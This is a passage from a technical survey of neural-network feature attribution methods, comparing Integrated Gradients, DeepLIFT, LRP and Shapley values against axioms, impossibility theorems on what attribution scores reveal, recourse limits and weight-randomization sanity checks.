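Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP also gives the two networks different scores. That is true if its rule leaves the biases out of the denominator, but not if it includes them:

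| Method | Scores for $f$ | Scores for $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| LRP, biases left out | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| LRP, biases included | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 |

RevealCancel passes this test but fails a simpler one, because its scores can change when the same function is computed with an extra linear unit. For $\text{ReLU}(a + b)$ with $a = 3$, $b = -2$ and a baseline of zero, the ReLU receives a positive part of 3 and a negative part of −2, and RevealCancel gives $a$ a score of 2 and $b$ a score of −1. If a linear unit first computes $d = a + b$ and passes it to the ReLU, the function is the same, but the ReLU now receives a single positive change of 1 and no negative part. Its multiplier is 1, so the scores become 3 and −2.

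DeepLIFT's failures on sensitivity (b) and symmetry follow from the same pair of networks. A network that computes $f - g$ returns zero for every input, yet at $(3, 1)$ Rescale gives $x_1$ a score of $1.5 - 2 = -0.5$ and $x_2$ a score of $-0.5 + 1 = 0.5$. The value of $f(3x_1, x_2) + g(3x_2, x_1)$ doesn't change when the inputs are swapped, yet at $(1, 1)$ Rescale gives $x_1$ a score of $1.5 - 1 = 0.5$ and $x_2$ a score of $-0.5 + 2 = 1.5$. These examples refute three entries in Sarpong and Commey's tables, two that credit DeepLIFT with these axioms and one, in a separate table, that lists the Rescale rule as implementation invariant.

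### Why the chain rule doesn't help

Sundararajan and colleagues trace the problem to the chain rule, which holds for derivatives but not, they argue, for ratios of finite differences. The formula they give for this needs some care. It concerns a single chain in which a unit $u$ feeds $v$ and $v$ feeds $w$. With $\Delta$ for the change in a unit between two inputs, it states that

$$\frac{\Delta w}{\Delta u} \neq \frac{\Delta w}{\Delta v} \cdot \frac{\Delta v}{\Delta u}$$

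But $\Delta v$ cancels on the right, so the two sides are equal when each unit has only one input and no denominator is zero. They can differ when a unit has more than one input.

A function of several inputs has one partial derivative for each input at any point where it is smooth, and the chain rule gives the same derivative however the function is split into steps. For a finite change, the ratio of output change to input change can depend on the other inputs. In the example, raising $x_1$ from 0 to 3 raises the output by 2 if $x_2$ is 0, but only by 1 if $x_2$ is 1, so the ratio for $x_1$ is 2/3 or 1/3 depending on $x_2$. DeepLIFT's multipliers combine as derivatives do because the method defines a whole network's multiplier that way, and the result depends on the intermediate steps.

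The two networks apply the threshold of 1 at different points. In $f$, the outer ReLU applies it to the combined inputs. This ReLU's input changes by 2 but its output changes by only 1, so Rescale halves both inputs' contributions, from 3 to 1.5 and from −1 to −0.5. In $g$, a ReLU applies the threshold to $x_1$ alone, so only the contribution of $x_1$ shrinks, from 3 to 2.

### Does the implementation matter?

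Sundararajan and colleagues regard such differences as a defect. A network often has more parameters than its function needs, so two training runs that start from different random weights can produce different weights but the same function. The explanations would then differ because of the random starting weights.

The opposing view is that an explanation should also cover how the model computes its output. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, which refers to the model's reasoning process. Two networks can compute the same outputs in different ways, and faithful explanations of them should then differ. On this view, the scores of 2 and −1 correctly reflect that $g$ applies its threshold to $x_1$ alone.

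This defence is reasonable for $f$ and $g$, but not in every case. Adding a linear unit that only sums two numbers before a ReLU hardly changes how a network computes its output, yet it changes RevealCancel's scores. Similarly, Captum's scores for the minimum function depend on whether the programmer calls the built-in version. Users also can't recover the computation from the scores, because a different function could produce the same 2 and −1.

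A method that breaks implementation invariance must also break linearity or sensitivity (b), because those two axioms together imply it. Let $F$ and $G$ be two networks that compute the same function. Then $F - G$ is always zero, so by sensitivity (b) every feature scores zero for it. By linearity, each of those scores is the feature's score for $F$ minus its score for $G$, so the two networks get the same scores. DeepLIFT keeps linearity but retains only a weak form of sensitivity (b), in which a feature scores zero if no connections lead from it to the output.

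The right view depends on what the user wants to know. For an auditor who asks whether a loan model's decisions depend on the applicant's postcode, $f$ and $g$ are interchangeable, so a difference in their scores is an error. An engineer inspecting the layers of one particular network has less reason to object to such a difference.

### Is Integrated Gradients the only method that satisfies the axioms?

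The Shapley value satisfies all six axioms too, so the axioms in the table don't single out Integrated Gradients. The original claim was narrower and concerned path methods, which replace the straight line with some other path $\gamma(t)$ from the baseline to the input:

$$R_i^\gamma = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\, \gamma_i'(t)\, dt$$

The scores add up to the same total for every path, but each input's share depends on the path. For $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline, the straight line gives each input ½. A path that raises $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. The Shapley value is the average of an input's scores over all paths that change one feature at a time.

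In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that path methods are the only ones that satisfy completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance, and that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that also preserves symmetry. They acknowledged that averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, also satisfy the axioms. For the minimum of two numbers, Integrated Gradients credits only the smaller input, while the Shapley value splits the credit evenly. They called a preference between these results somewhat subjective, but objected to the Shapley value's computing time and its use of unfamiliar inputs. Later work found counterexamples to both uniqueness claims.

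For the first step, Sundararajan and colleagues relied on a theorem about cost sharing that Eric Friedman proved in 2004. Lundstrom and colleagues show that its assumptions don't fit neural networks. In Friedman's setting, costs never fall when demand rises, and nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as a feature increases, so attribution has to allow negative scores. Allowing negative scores also permits paths on which a feature reverses direction, which Friedman's theorem doesn't cover.

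A path that doubles back can give an input a negative score even when raising that input never lowers the output. For the function $x_1 x_2$, suppose the path starts at $(0, 0)$, goes right, up, left and down around the unit square, then goes right and up again to end at $(1, 1)$. Each upward move adds 1 to the score of $x_2$, because $x_1$ is 1 there. The move to the left subtracts 1 from the score of $x_1$, because $x_2$ is 1, and the other moves add nothing. The final scores are −1 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$. They add up to the output, and the method satisfies the other three axioms of the first step. But $x_1$ has a negative score although raising it never lowers the output anywhere in the square, which is impossible with an average over steadily moving paths.

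Lundstrom and colleagues rule out such methods with an extra axiom, non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no feature may get a negative score if the output never falls as the features move from their baseline towards their actual values. The only methods that satisfy it along with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) are weighted averages over monotone paths, on which no feature moves back towards its baseline. Lundstrom and colleagues prove this for smooth functions and extend it to ReLU networks, except where the paths run along points without a derivative.

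The second step fails because the symmetry axiom applies only when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) shows that a method can satisfy the axiom as written by using the straight line in those cases and other paths elsewhere. An artificial example for two inputs uses the straight line when they are equal and otherwise raises $x_1$ first. For $x_1 x_2$, it attributes ½ to each input at $(1, 1)$, but at $(2, 1)$ it attributes 0 to $x_1$ and 2 to $x_2$, where Integrated Gradients attributes 1 to each.

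Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repair this step by adding an axiom of scale invariance: the scores must not change when a feature's units change, as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, provided the model and the baseline change to match. We can then rescale every feature so that its baseline value is 0 and its actual value is 1. All the features now have equal values, so symmetry applies to every pair and forces the path to be the straight line. Among methods that use a single, steadily moving path, only Integrated Gradients satisfies both symmetry and scale invariance.

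They also prove three results that do not assume a single path, each with an axiom that the Shapley value breaks:

- Proportionality applies when the output depends only on the sum of the features, and requires scores in proportion to the features' values, measured from a zero baseline. For $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 10)$ at $a = 11$ and $b = 1$, Integrated Gradients divides the output in the ratio 11 to 1, whereas the Shapley values are in the ratio 3 to 1. Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies this axiom together with completeness, linearity, scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity.
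- Symmetric monotonicity compares features across models. If one model is at least as responsive to one feature as another model is to another feature, everywhere between baseline and input, then the first feature's score per unit of change must be at least as large. For smooth functions, only Integrated Gradients combines this with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b).
- A rule for products of powers divides the credit according to the exponents. For $x_1^{100} x_2$ at $(2, 2)$ with a zero baseline, $x_1$ gets 100/101 of the output, while the Shapley value gives each input half. For smooth functions, this rule and a continuity condition are enough to determine Integrated Gradients.

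The case for Integrated Gradients thus rests on whether one of these extra axioms suits the application. Proportionality makes sense for investors who put money into a common fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it is less obviously right for machine learning. They doubt that there is a single best method, since no cost-sharing method can have every desirable property. Their theorems also have little bearing on DeepLIFT, because they assume implementation invariance by defining an attribution method as something that depends only on the function, the input and the baseline.

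### What DeepLIFT guarantees about stability

In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose four further axioms for reliability. The axioms require that scores change little when the input, the model's parameters or the data distribution changes slightly, and that features carrying the same information receive consistent scores. They prove that DeepLIFT meets the first three requirements as long as no unit is at the point of switching on or off, but breaks the fourth in general.

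The proof of the positive result assumes that DeepLIFT's multipliers stay constant while the same units are on, but under the Rescale rule they can change. In the threshold network $\text{ReLU}(x - 10)$ with a baseline of 0, the multiplier is 1/11 at $x = 11$ and 2/12 at $x = 12$. The result still holds because the multiplier changes gradually.

For Rescale in a ReLU network, the condition about switching is stricter than necessary, since the threshold network's score doesn't jump where its unit switches on. A jump can occur if the baseline puts a unit exactly at its switching point, as a zero baseline does to every unit in a network without biases. In the network for the minimum of two numbers, for example, the scores are 0 and 2 at $(3, 2)$ but 2 and 0 at $(2, 3)$, and the credit jumps from one input to the other where the two are equal.

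The negative result concerns redundant features, such as a person's height in inches and in centimetres. Sengupta and colleagues use a linear model, $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ with unequal weights, and let the two features become equal. DeepLIFT still scores the features in proportion to their weights, but the proof assumes that consistency requires equal scores.

This is a conflict between axioms more than a fault in DeepLIFT. At $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline, completeness and sensitivity (b) require the function $x_1$'s whole output of 1 to be attributed to the first feature, and $x_2$'s to the second. By linearity, the scores for $3x_1 + x_2$ must then be 3 and 1. Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the Shapley value give the same scores, so they also break the redundancy axiom. Equal scores would reflect that the two features are interchangeable in the data, but would misstate what the model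 does with each.

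## Can any method of this kind be guaranteed to tell us how the model behaves?

The axioms govern how scores divide the change in output from baseline to input among the features. But users often want to know what the model would do if the input were slightly different. A loan applicant asks whether a higher income would help, and a developer asks whether the prediction depends on a suspicious patch of background. Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for questions like these, scores that satisfy completeness and linearity can be no better than guessing.

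### One score, opposite slopes

For example, if a model has only one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, then by completeness that feature must receive the whole change in output, $f(1) - f(0)$, whatever the function does in between.

| Function between 0 and 1 | Score at 1 | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $t$ | 1 | 1 |
| $3t$ up to $t = 0.5$, then $2 - t$ | 1 | −1 |
| $2t$ up to $t = 0.5$, then constant at 1 | 1 | 0 |
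| $t$ up to $t = 0.5$, then $1 - t$ | 0 | −1 |

The first three functions get the same score, but a small increase in the feature raises the output of the first, lowers that of the second and leaves the third unchanged. The last function gets a score of zero although its output responds to the feature at every point. The first three functions also have the same outputs at 0 and 1, so knowing those outputs as well doesn't help tell them apart. All of these functions are ordinary. The second, for example, is a network with two ReLUs, $3\,\text{ReLU}(t) - 4\,\text{ReLU}(t - 0.5)$.

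The problem remains with more features. Suppose the model is a sum of one-feature functions, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$. Linearity allows us to score each term separately. If a feature scores zero for every term that doesn't contain it, completeness fixes the score of feature $i$ at $f_i(x_i) - f_i(x_i^0)$. Each $f_i$ can bend between the baseline and the input like the functions in the table, so we again can't infer anything about the slope at the input from the score.

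### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result as a hypothesis test. The user has two rival hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the input. For example, $H_1$ might be that a small increase in income raises the output, and $H_0$ that it lowers it. The user sees the attribution scores and picks one hypothesis using any rule, including a randomized one.

Two numbers describe how good the test is. Its sensitivity (a statistical term, unrelated to the sensitivity axioms) is the probability of picking $H_1$ when $H_1$ is true, for whichever such model makes that probability lowest. Its specificity is the corresponding worst-case probability of picking $H_0$ when $H_0$ is true. For any complete and linear method,

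$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A user who ignores the scores and picks $H_1$ with probability $p$ has sensitivity $p$ and specificity $1 - p$, which reaches this bound. So no test based on the scores can do better than random guessing in the worst case.

The proof uses the same idea as the one-variable example. It starts with one model for which $H_1$ holds and another for which $H_0$ holds. Without changing either model near the input, we can change one of them farther from it until both get identical scores. The test uses only the scores, so it picks $H_1$ with the same probability $q$ for both models. Its sensitivity is therefore at most $q$ and its specificity at most $1 - q$, so they add up to at most 1.

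This needs two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough to allow the bending. Neural networks easily meet this condition, because ReLU networks can compute any function made of finitely many linear pieces. Second, the baseline, or at least part of it if it is a distribution, must lie outside the neighbourhood that the hypotheses are about. Otherwise there would be no room to bend the function.

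The first assumption matters. The networks without biases that Hesse and colleagues trained don't satisfy it when the baseline is zero, because their gradient is constant on the line from zero to the input. So dividing a feature's Integrated Gradients score by its value gives the exact slope, provided the value isn't zero.

The theorem concerns what a user can infer from attribution scores that are complete and linear. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both produce such scores, so completeness and linearity are compatible. Later papers sometimes misreport the theorem as a conflict between axioms. Sarpong and Commey, for instance, describe it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

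### Does it apply to DeepLIFT?

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers attributions that depend only on the function a network computes. DeepLIFT's scores also depend on how the network computes it, so the theorem as stated doesn't apply to DeepLIFT. The following argument, which is not in their paper, suggests that the theorem's conclusion still applies.

Each counterexample is a sum of one-feature functions, so we can build it as a network with a branch of ReLUs for each feature and a final unit that adds the branches. The Linear rule passes each branch's change in output back with a weight of 1. Each branch has only one input, so by completeness that input receives the branch's whole change in output. DeepLIFT's score for feature $i$ is therefore $f_i(x_i) - f_i(x_i^0)$, the same as for Integrated Gradients, with either Rescale or RevealCancel. For the network $3\,\text{ReLU}(t) - 4\,\text{ReLU}(t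 - 0.5)$, the Rescale multipliers of the two ReLUs are 1 and ½, which gives $3 - 4 \times ½ = 1$, the same score as for $f(t) = t$.

Two networks with opposite behaviour near the input can thus have identical DeepLIFT scores, and the rest of the proof still applies. Neither network multiplies units together, so DeepLIFT is complete on both. The result isn't limited to an unusual architecture, because a wide enough fully connected network can represent either one by setting the weights between branches to zero. DeepLIFT's scores depend on how a network is implemented, but that doesn't help here because the two networks get the same scores.

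Gradient times input is not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also doesn't cover LRP's epsilon rule in ReLU networks with biases, where the rule equals gradient times input. Both give the second function in the table a score of −1. As a local attribution, this has the correct sign for a small change, but as a global attribution it poorly explains how the output got from 0 to 1.

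### How often are the scores misleading?

A worst-case theorem does not show how common the bad cases are. A test could fail on a few contrived functions but still work on every network anyone trains.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for one simple class of models, the sign of the score is wrong at least a quarter of the time. The proof relies on a baseline with a mean of zero, although the proposition doesn't list this as a condition. A made-up example shows how such a fraction can arise. A function has slope $a$ from 0 to 0.5 and slope $b$ from 0.5 to 1, with both slopes drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. The score at 1 is $(a + b)/2$, whereas the slope there is $b$. Their signs disagree when $a$ and $b$ have opposite signs and $a$ is larger in size. Each condition holds half the time, independently of the other, so the score has the wrong sign in a quarter of cases.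 If the bend is at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the score depends mostly on $a$, and its sign is wrong in 47% of cases.

The paper also includes experiments on trained networks, with both tabular and image data. For each dataset, the experiments used 10 networks and 20 test examples, and compared the effect the scores implied a feature change would have with its actual effect on the network's output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were often close to random guessing. Twenty examples is a small sample, and DeepLIFT's own scores would need a separate test. But nobody designed these networks to fool an attribution method, so the results are evidence that the problem isn't limited to contrived functions.

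Work on Shapley values reaches a similar conclusion. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) responded to the complaint that earlier counterexamples to SHAP were artificial. In *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, they show that the scores can mislead a human decision-maker for arbitrarily many classifiers with yes-or-no features, and that regression models have the same problem.

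### Small changes and the plain gradient

The plain gradient isn't complete either, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove a positive result for it: it is enough to answer questions about a sufficiently small neighbourhood of the input. How small depends on how fast the slope changes. If the slope of a one-variable function changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, then

$$\bigl|f(x + h) - f(x) - h f'(x)\bigr| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\beta h^2$$

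so the gradient correctly predicts whether the output rises or falls for any step shorter than $2|f'(x)|/\beta$. A ReLU network is linear until some unit switches on or off, so there the gradient is exact up to the nearest switch. For the function that ends in $2 - t$, the slope of −1 at $t = 1$ correctly predicts that lowering $t$ raises the output, but only as far as 0.5.

The user has to know how large this neighbourhood is, and the gradient alone doesn't reveal it. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) turn this into a general criterion for when an explanation is informative. Suppose an observer knows that the model belongs to some class of functions, and knows its output for one input. The explanation rules out some functions in the class. Günther and colleagues call it informative only if the remaining functions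 have a lower Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a group of functions can fit random labels of +1 and −1 on a random sample of points.

For linear functions with bounded weights, the gradient is as informative as possible, because the output and the gradient together determine the whole function. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient becomes uninformative if the functions may deviate from a straight line by even a tiny amount. For example, a ripple of $0.001 \sin(10{,}000\,t)$ is invisible on a graph, but its slope reaches 10, so the gradient at one point may reflect only the ripple. They prove the same for the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1. In the proof, they take the function that fits the random labels best and alter it in a tiny region around the input, so that its gradient there matches the model's. The sample points lie outside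 this region, so the fit doesn't change.

To be informative, the gradient must be limited in size and must also change slowly from place to place. Alternatively, the developer can guarantee that the explanation is stable by stating a radius around the input within which the gradient changes no faster than a given rate. The gradient is then informative over all differentiable functions with bounded gradients.

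SHAP evaluates the model over a much larger part of the input space, but the results are similar. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, and informative for trees of limited depth if the sample is large enough.

Günther and colleagues leave open whether their result covers Integrated Gradients, because this method uses gradients along a whole line. Their argument seems to extend to it when there are at least two features and a single fixed baseline. One can take the function that best fits the random labels and replace it with the model's own function inside a thin tube around the line from baseline to input, with a smooth transition at the edge. Random sample points almost never fall on that line, so a thin enough tube avoids them all. The altered function then fits the labels just as well and has the same Integrated Gradients scores as the model. If this is right,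 these scores are also uninformative over all differentiable functions.

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current methods could satisfy this right unless the developer also discloses how simple or how stable the model is. But their criterion is strict because it assumes the observer knows almost nothing about the model, and a trained network is far from an arbitrary differentiable function. It is still unclear which properties of trained networks someone could verify and state alongside the attribution scores.

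### Advice that is both useful and steady

A rejected loan applicant may want recourse, meaning a change within their power that would get a better decision. We can read attribution scores as advice to raise the features with positive scores and lower those with negative ones. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) set two requirements for such advice. The scores must point towards a good enough outcome whenever the person can reach one within some fixed distance. They must also be continuous, so that nearly identical people don't get completely different advice.

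They prove that for any reasonable measure of a good outcome, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method does both. Unlike the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, this result doesn't assume completeness or linearity, so it covers DeepLIFT, the plain gradient and methods not yet invented.

The function $f(x) = x^2$ shows why. Suppose a person wants to raise the output by at least 2 and can change $x$ by at most 2. If $x$ is between −0.5 and 0.5, a large enough change in either direction works. Above 0.5 only increasing $x$ works, so the score must be positive, and below −0.5 only decreasing $x$ works, so it must be negative. A continuous score must therefore be zero somewhere in between, where it indicates no direction even though both would work. SmoothGrad's score is $2x$, which is zero at $x = 0$.

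Integrated Gradients fails more widely on $f(x) = e^{-x^2}$, a bell-shaped curve, for someone who wants to lower the output. With a baseline of 0, its score is $f(x) - 1$, which is negative everywhere except at 0. If the sign is read as the direction to move, everyone with a nonzero score should move left, but this would raise the output for someone well to the right of the peak. DeepLIFT would give the same score, because completeness alone determines it when there is only one feature.

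As a practical example, Fokkema and colleagues also built a program that rejects profile pictures with too little contrast between the person and the background. For one rejected picture, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all gave every pixel a score of zero, even though darkening the background enough would have made the program accept it.

Some models permit both recourse and continuity. If the set of accepted inputs is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two accepted inputs stays inside the set, every rejected person has a single nearest accepted point, and that point moves smoothly as the person's features change. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but few deep networks will. For other models, Fokkema and colleagues would rather give up continuity than recourse, or report a set of directions instead of a single one. In the example of $x^2$, reporting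 a set means telling people near zero that they can move in either direction.

### Narrower questions and direct queries

Attribution scores still have meaning despite the theorems. Sarpong and Commey argue that this meaning depends on the assumptions behind a score, such as the baseline, and that researchers should report those assumptions. A score of 1 in the first table correctly measures how far the output rose from the baseline, but it doesn't predict what a small change would do.

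Another response is to give up completeness. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) does this because it considers completeness too restrictive, but it keeps linearity. It first defines scores for indicator functions, which are 1 inside some region and 0 outside it. Sums of these functions can approximate any continuous model on a bounded range of inputs, so adding up their scores gives scores for the model. Dropping completeness removes one premise of the theorem, but does not by itself show that the new scores predict the model's behaviour.

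Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first. Once the user has a specific question about a small region of inputs, such as whether a slightly higher income would ever lower the output, a program can test it by running the model on altered inputs. They prove that enough of these queries give a reliable answer, and conclude that this direct approach can outperform more complicated attribution methods.

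The number of queries needed depends on how rare the behaviour is. If a fraction $q$ of the altered inputs in the region would reveal it, the chance that $n$ random queries all miss it is $(1 - q)^n$. For $q = 5\%$, 59 queries bring this chance below 5%. This approach uses no attribution method, and the formula doesn't depend on the number of features.

But 59 queries answer only one question, and asking a separate question about each of the 50,176 pixels in a photograph would take almost three million. DeepLIFT scores all those pixels with about as much computation as four forward passes. Direct queries therefore work well for checking a handful of features but poorly for finding them among thousands. One compromise is to use the scores to choose candidates and then query the model about those. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the right features will be among the candidates, so this works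 only as well as the scores do on that kind of network.

### When features carry the same information

The results so far concern a single trained model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a limit on what we can learn from rankings across retrained models when features are correlated. For example, lenders' data often contain both income and the ratio of debt to income, and one partly predicts the other.

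They start from one importance number per feature for each model, such as the average size of its scores over many inputs, and ask three things of a ranking:

- It is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that training could produce.
- It is complete if it ranks every pair, with no ties. This has nothing to do with completeness of scores.

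The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events.

The proof is short. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it puts income first for every model. But at least one model relies more on the debt ratio, so the ranking is unfaithful to that model.

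The assumption is plausible when the features are interchangeable in the data and training does not inherently favor any of them, so that the random seed decides which one the model relies on. For neural networks, Caraker and colleagues state the result on the condition that training produces a dominant feature in each group. Most of their measurements concern SHAP and boosted decision trees, which are sequences of small trees that each correct the errors of those before it. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

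Allowing features to tie avoids this problem. Averaging the importance numbers over many independently trained models gives interchangeable features nearly equal values. Caraker and colleagues report that with 25 models or more, fewer than 1% of comparisons flip. For a large network, training 25 copies would take far more compute than producing any of the explanations.

Attributions can differ with the type of model as well as with retraining. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports 93,510 comparisons of attributions from accurate models, including trees, linear models and neural networks. Attributions differed much more between models of different types than between models of the same type, even when the models were trained on the same split of the data. They also varied considerably among neural networks, which the paper's theorem does not explain.

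Whether such disagreement is a fault depends on what the explanation is for. Suppose one model gives income a weight of 0.9 and the debt ratio 0.1, with both features on the same scale, and another model reverses the weights. Their predictions may be nearly identical for typical applicants but will differ for someone with a high income and heavy debts, so accurate explanations of the two models should differ too. A scientist who wants to know which feature matters in the world should prefer the average over many models, even though it leaves some features tied. A lender that must explain a decision needs the scores of the model that made it, because the average may describe none of the 25 models.

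## Do the scores change when the model changes?

Despite the impossibility theorems, we can still require something weaker of an attribution method, and test it on any trained network. If we destroy what the network has learned, the explanation of its output should change. An edge detector fails this test because it outlines the objects in a photograph without using a network, yet its output looks much like some heatmaps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) made this comparison and introduced a test to identify attribution methods that behave the same way.

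### Replacing trained weights with random ones

Adebayo and colleagues computed a map for the trained network, replaced the weights of its output layer with random numbers, and computed the map again. They then randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until no trained weights remained. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the trained weights in the others. They ran the test on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, and on smaller networks for pictures of digits and clothes.

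They compared maps by the rank correlation of the pixels' scores, taken both with their signs and as absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 when they are identical, and a measure that compares the directions of edges.

The plain gradient passed, as did Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map by weighting the activations of the last convolutional layer by their gradients. Guided Backpropagation failed. In one example, it produced virtually indistinguishable maps for a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays and for the same network with entirely random weights.

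For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation between the original and new scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The correlation stayed high when the signs of the scores were ignored, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The outline comes from the input, because both methods multiply by it. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers instead of a gradient, the image's structure still dominated the result.

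DeepLIFT scores each pixel by multiplying its difference from the baseline by a factor that depends on the network's weights. With a black baseline, every background pixel of a handwritten digit therefore scores zero whatever the weights are, and the map always has the shape of the digit. Those zeros are correct, but they make the map a poor guide to whether the network has learned anything.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, measured how much this factor matters. Leaving it out of Integrated Gradients nearly halved the SSIM between the maps before and after randomisation. DeepLIFT's maps without the factor also changed when the weights were randomised. For BERT, a language model they trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the scores changed with or without the factor. Each word enters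 BERT as a long list of numbers, and the word's score is the sum of the scores for those numbers, in which positive and negative values largely cancel.

A network with random weights can produce maps that outline objects, even when the gradient isn't multiplied by the input. In a network that adds up the ReLU outputs of one convolutional layer, a pixel's derivative depends only on the filter's weights and on which nearby ReLUs are on. Within a uniform area, the pattern of active ReLUs is the same around every pixel, so the derivatives are equal. The pattern changes at an edge, which makes the edge visible in the map.

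### Why some methods ignore the last layers

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found that many other modified backward passes fail the test, and proved why some of them must. Several of these methods use the $z^+$ rule, which passes relevance only to the units that push a unit's input up:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{[w_{ji}\, x_i]^+}{\sum_k [w_{jk}\, x_k]^+}\, R_j$$

Here $[a]^+$ is $a$ if $a$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation and one common setting of LRP follow this rule. Its shares are never negative, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries, and the backward pass is a product of such matrices.

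To see what such a product does, suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes two thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below it and one third to that unit's neighbour. Each layer's matrix, multiplied by 3 to avoid fractions, has the rows $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$.

| Layers | Rows of the product | Where relevance from the first unit ends up | Cosine of the angle between the columns |
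|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1), (1, 2) | 66.7% and 33.3% | 0.8 |
| 2 | (5, 4), (4, 5) | 55.6% and 44.4% | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13), (13, 14) | 51.9% and 48.1% | 0.997 |
| 4 | (41, 40), (40, 41) | 50.6% and 49.4% | 0.9997 |

After four layers, relevance that started at either unit has spread almost evenly, so the map at the bottom hardly shows which unit mattered at the top. If the upper layers send down the signal $(1, -2)$ instead, the result is $(-39, -42)$, nearly the same map with its sign reversed.

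The columns of the product are becoming multiples of a single column. A matrix whose columns are all multiples of one column has rank one, and it turns every signal into a multiple of the same map. Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices approaches rank one, provided that the matrices converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are perpendicular. In their proof, the cone that contains the columns narrows with each multiplication, because mixing vectors with positive weights gives a vector that lies between them.

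Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the speed of this process matters. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices shaped like the layers of VGG-16, an image network with 16 layers of weights, the columns agreed to within rounding error after seven multiplications. Convolutional layers slow the process because each filter spreads relevance over only a small area.

The scores are especially insensitive to changes in the last layers. The lower layers divide up the scores using activations from the forward pass, which the upper layers don't affect. Once the product of the lower layers' matrices is close to rank one, the upper layers can change only the overall size or sign of the map, even though they determine whether the model predicts "cat" or "dog".

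Guided Backpropagation fails for a different reason. It discards negative signals, which makes its backward pass nonlinear, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Sixt and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Nie and colleagues in which the method tends to reconstruct the input. They also confirmed that a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code had kept the method's maps identical when the early layers were randomized. With their own code, the maps changed when the early layers were randomized, but not when only the last layer was.

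### How DeepLIFT passed

Sixt and colleagues tested a small network with six layers of weights, trained on the tiny photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, as well as VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which were trained on ImageNet. They used 200 images and three tests:

- In the random-logit test, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a class chosen at random.
- In the weight test, they randomised the layers from the output down. Because some maps merely changed sign, they also compared the original with the reversed map and kept the higher SSIM.
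- In the test of cosine similarity convergence, they replaced the signal at a late layer with random vectors and sent these back through the network. They then measured the cosine of the angle between the results, where 1 means the same direction.

The methods fell into two groups. In the first, the maps for the correct and the random class had an SSIM very close to 1 and stayed almost the same when some convolutional layers were randomized. For one photograph, the maps that LRP with the $z^+$ rule produced for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" differed by a total of 0.0004 over the whole image. In the second group, which included DeepLIFT and the plain gradient, the SSIM between the two classes' maps was between 0.4 and 0.8.

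The test with random vectors gave the same result. For nearly all the modified methods, the cosine similarity rose to at least 0.99 as the vectors moved back through the layers toward the input. Even on the small network, the median for the $z^+$ rule was within a millionth of 1. DeepLIFT and LRP's basic rule (the epsilon rule without its $\epsilon$) did not converge. The basic rule equals gradient times input in these networks, so Sixt and colleagues count it as a gradient method, which leaves DeepLIFT as the only modified method that passed.

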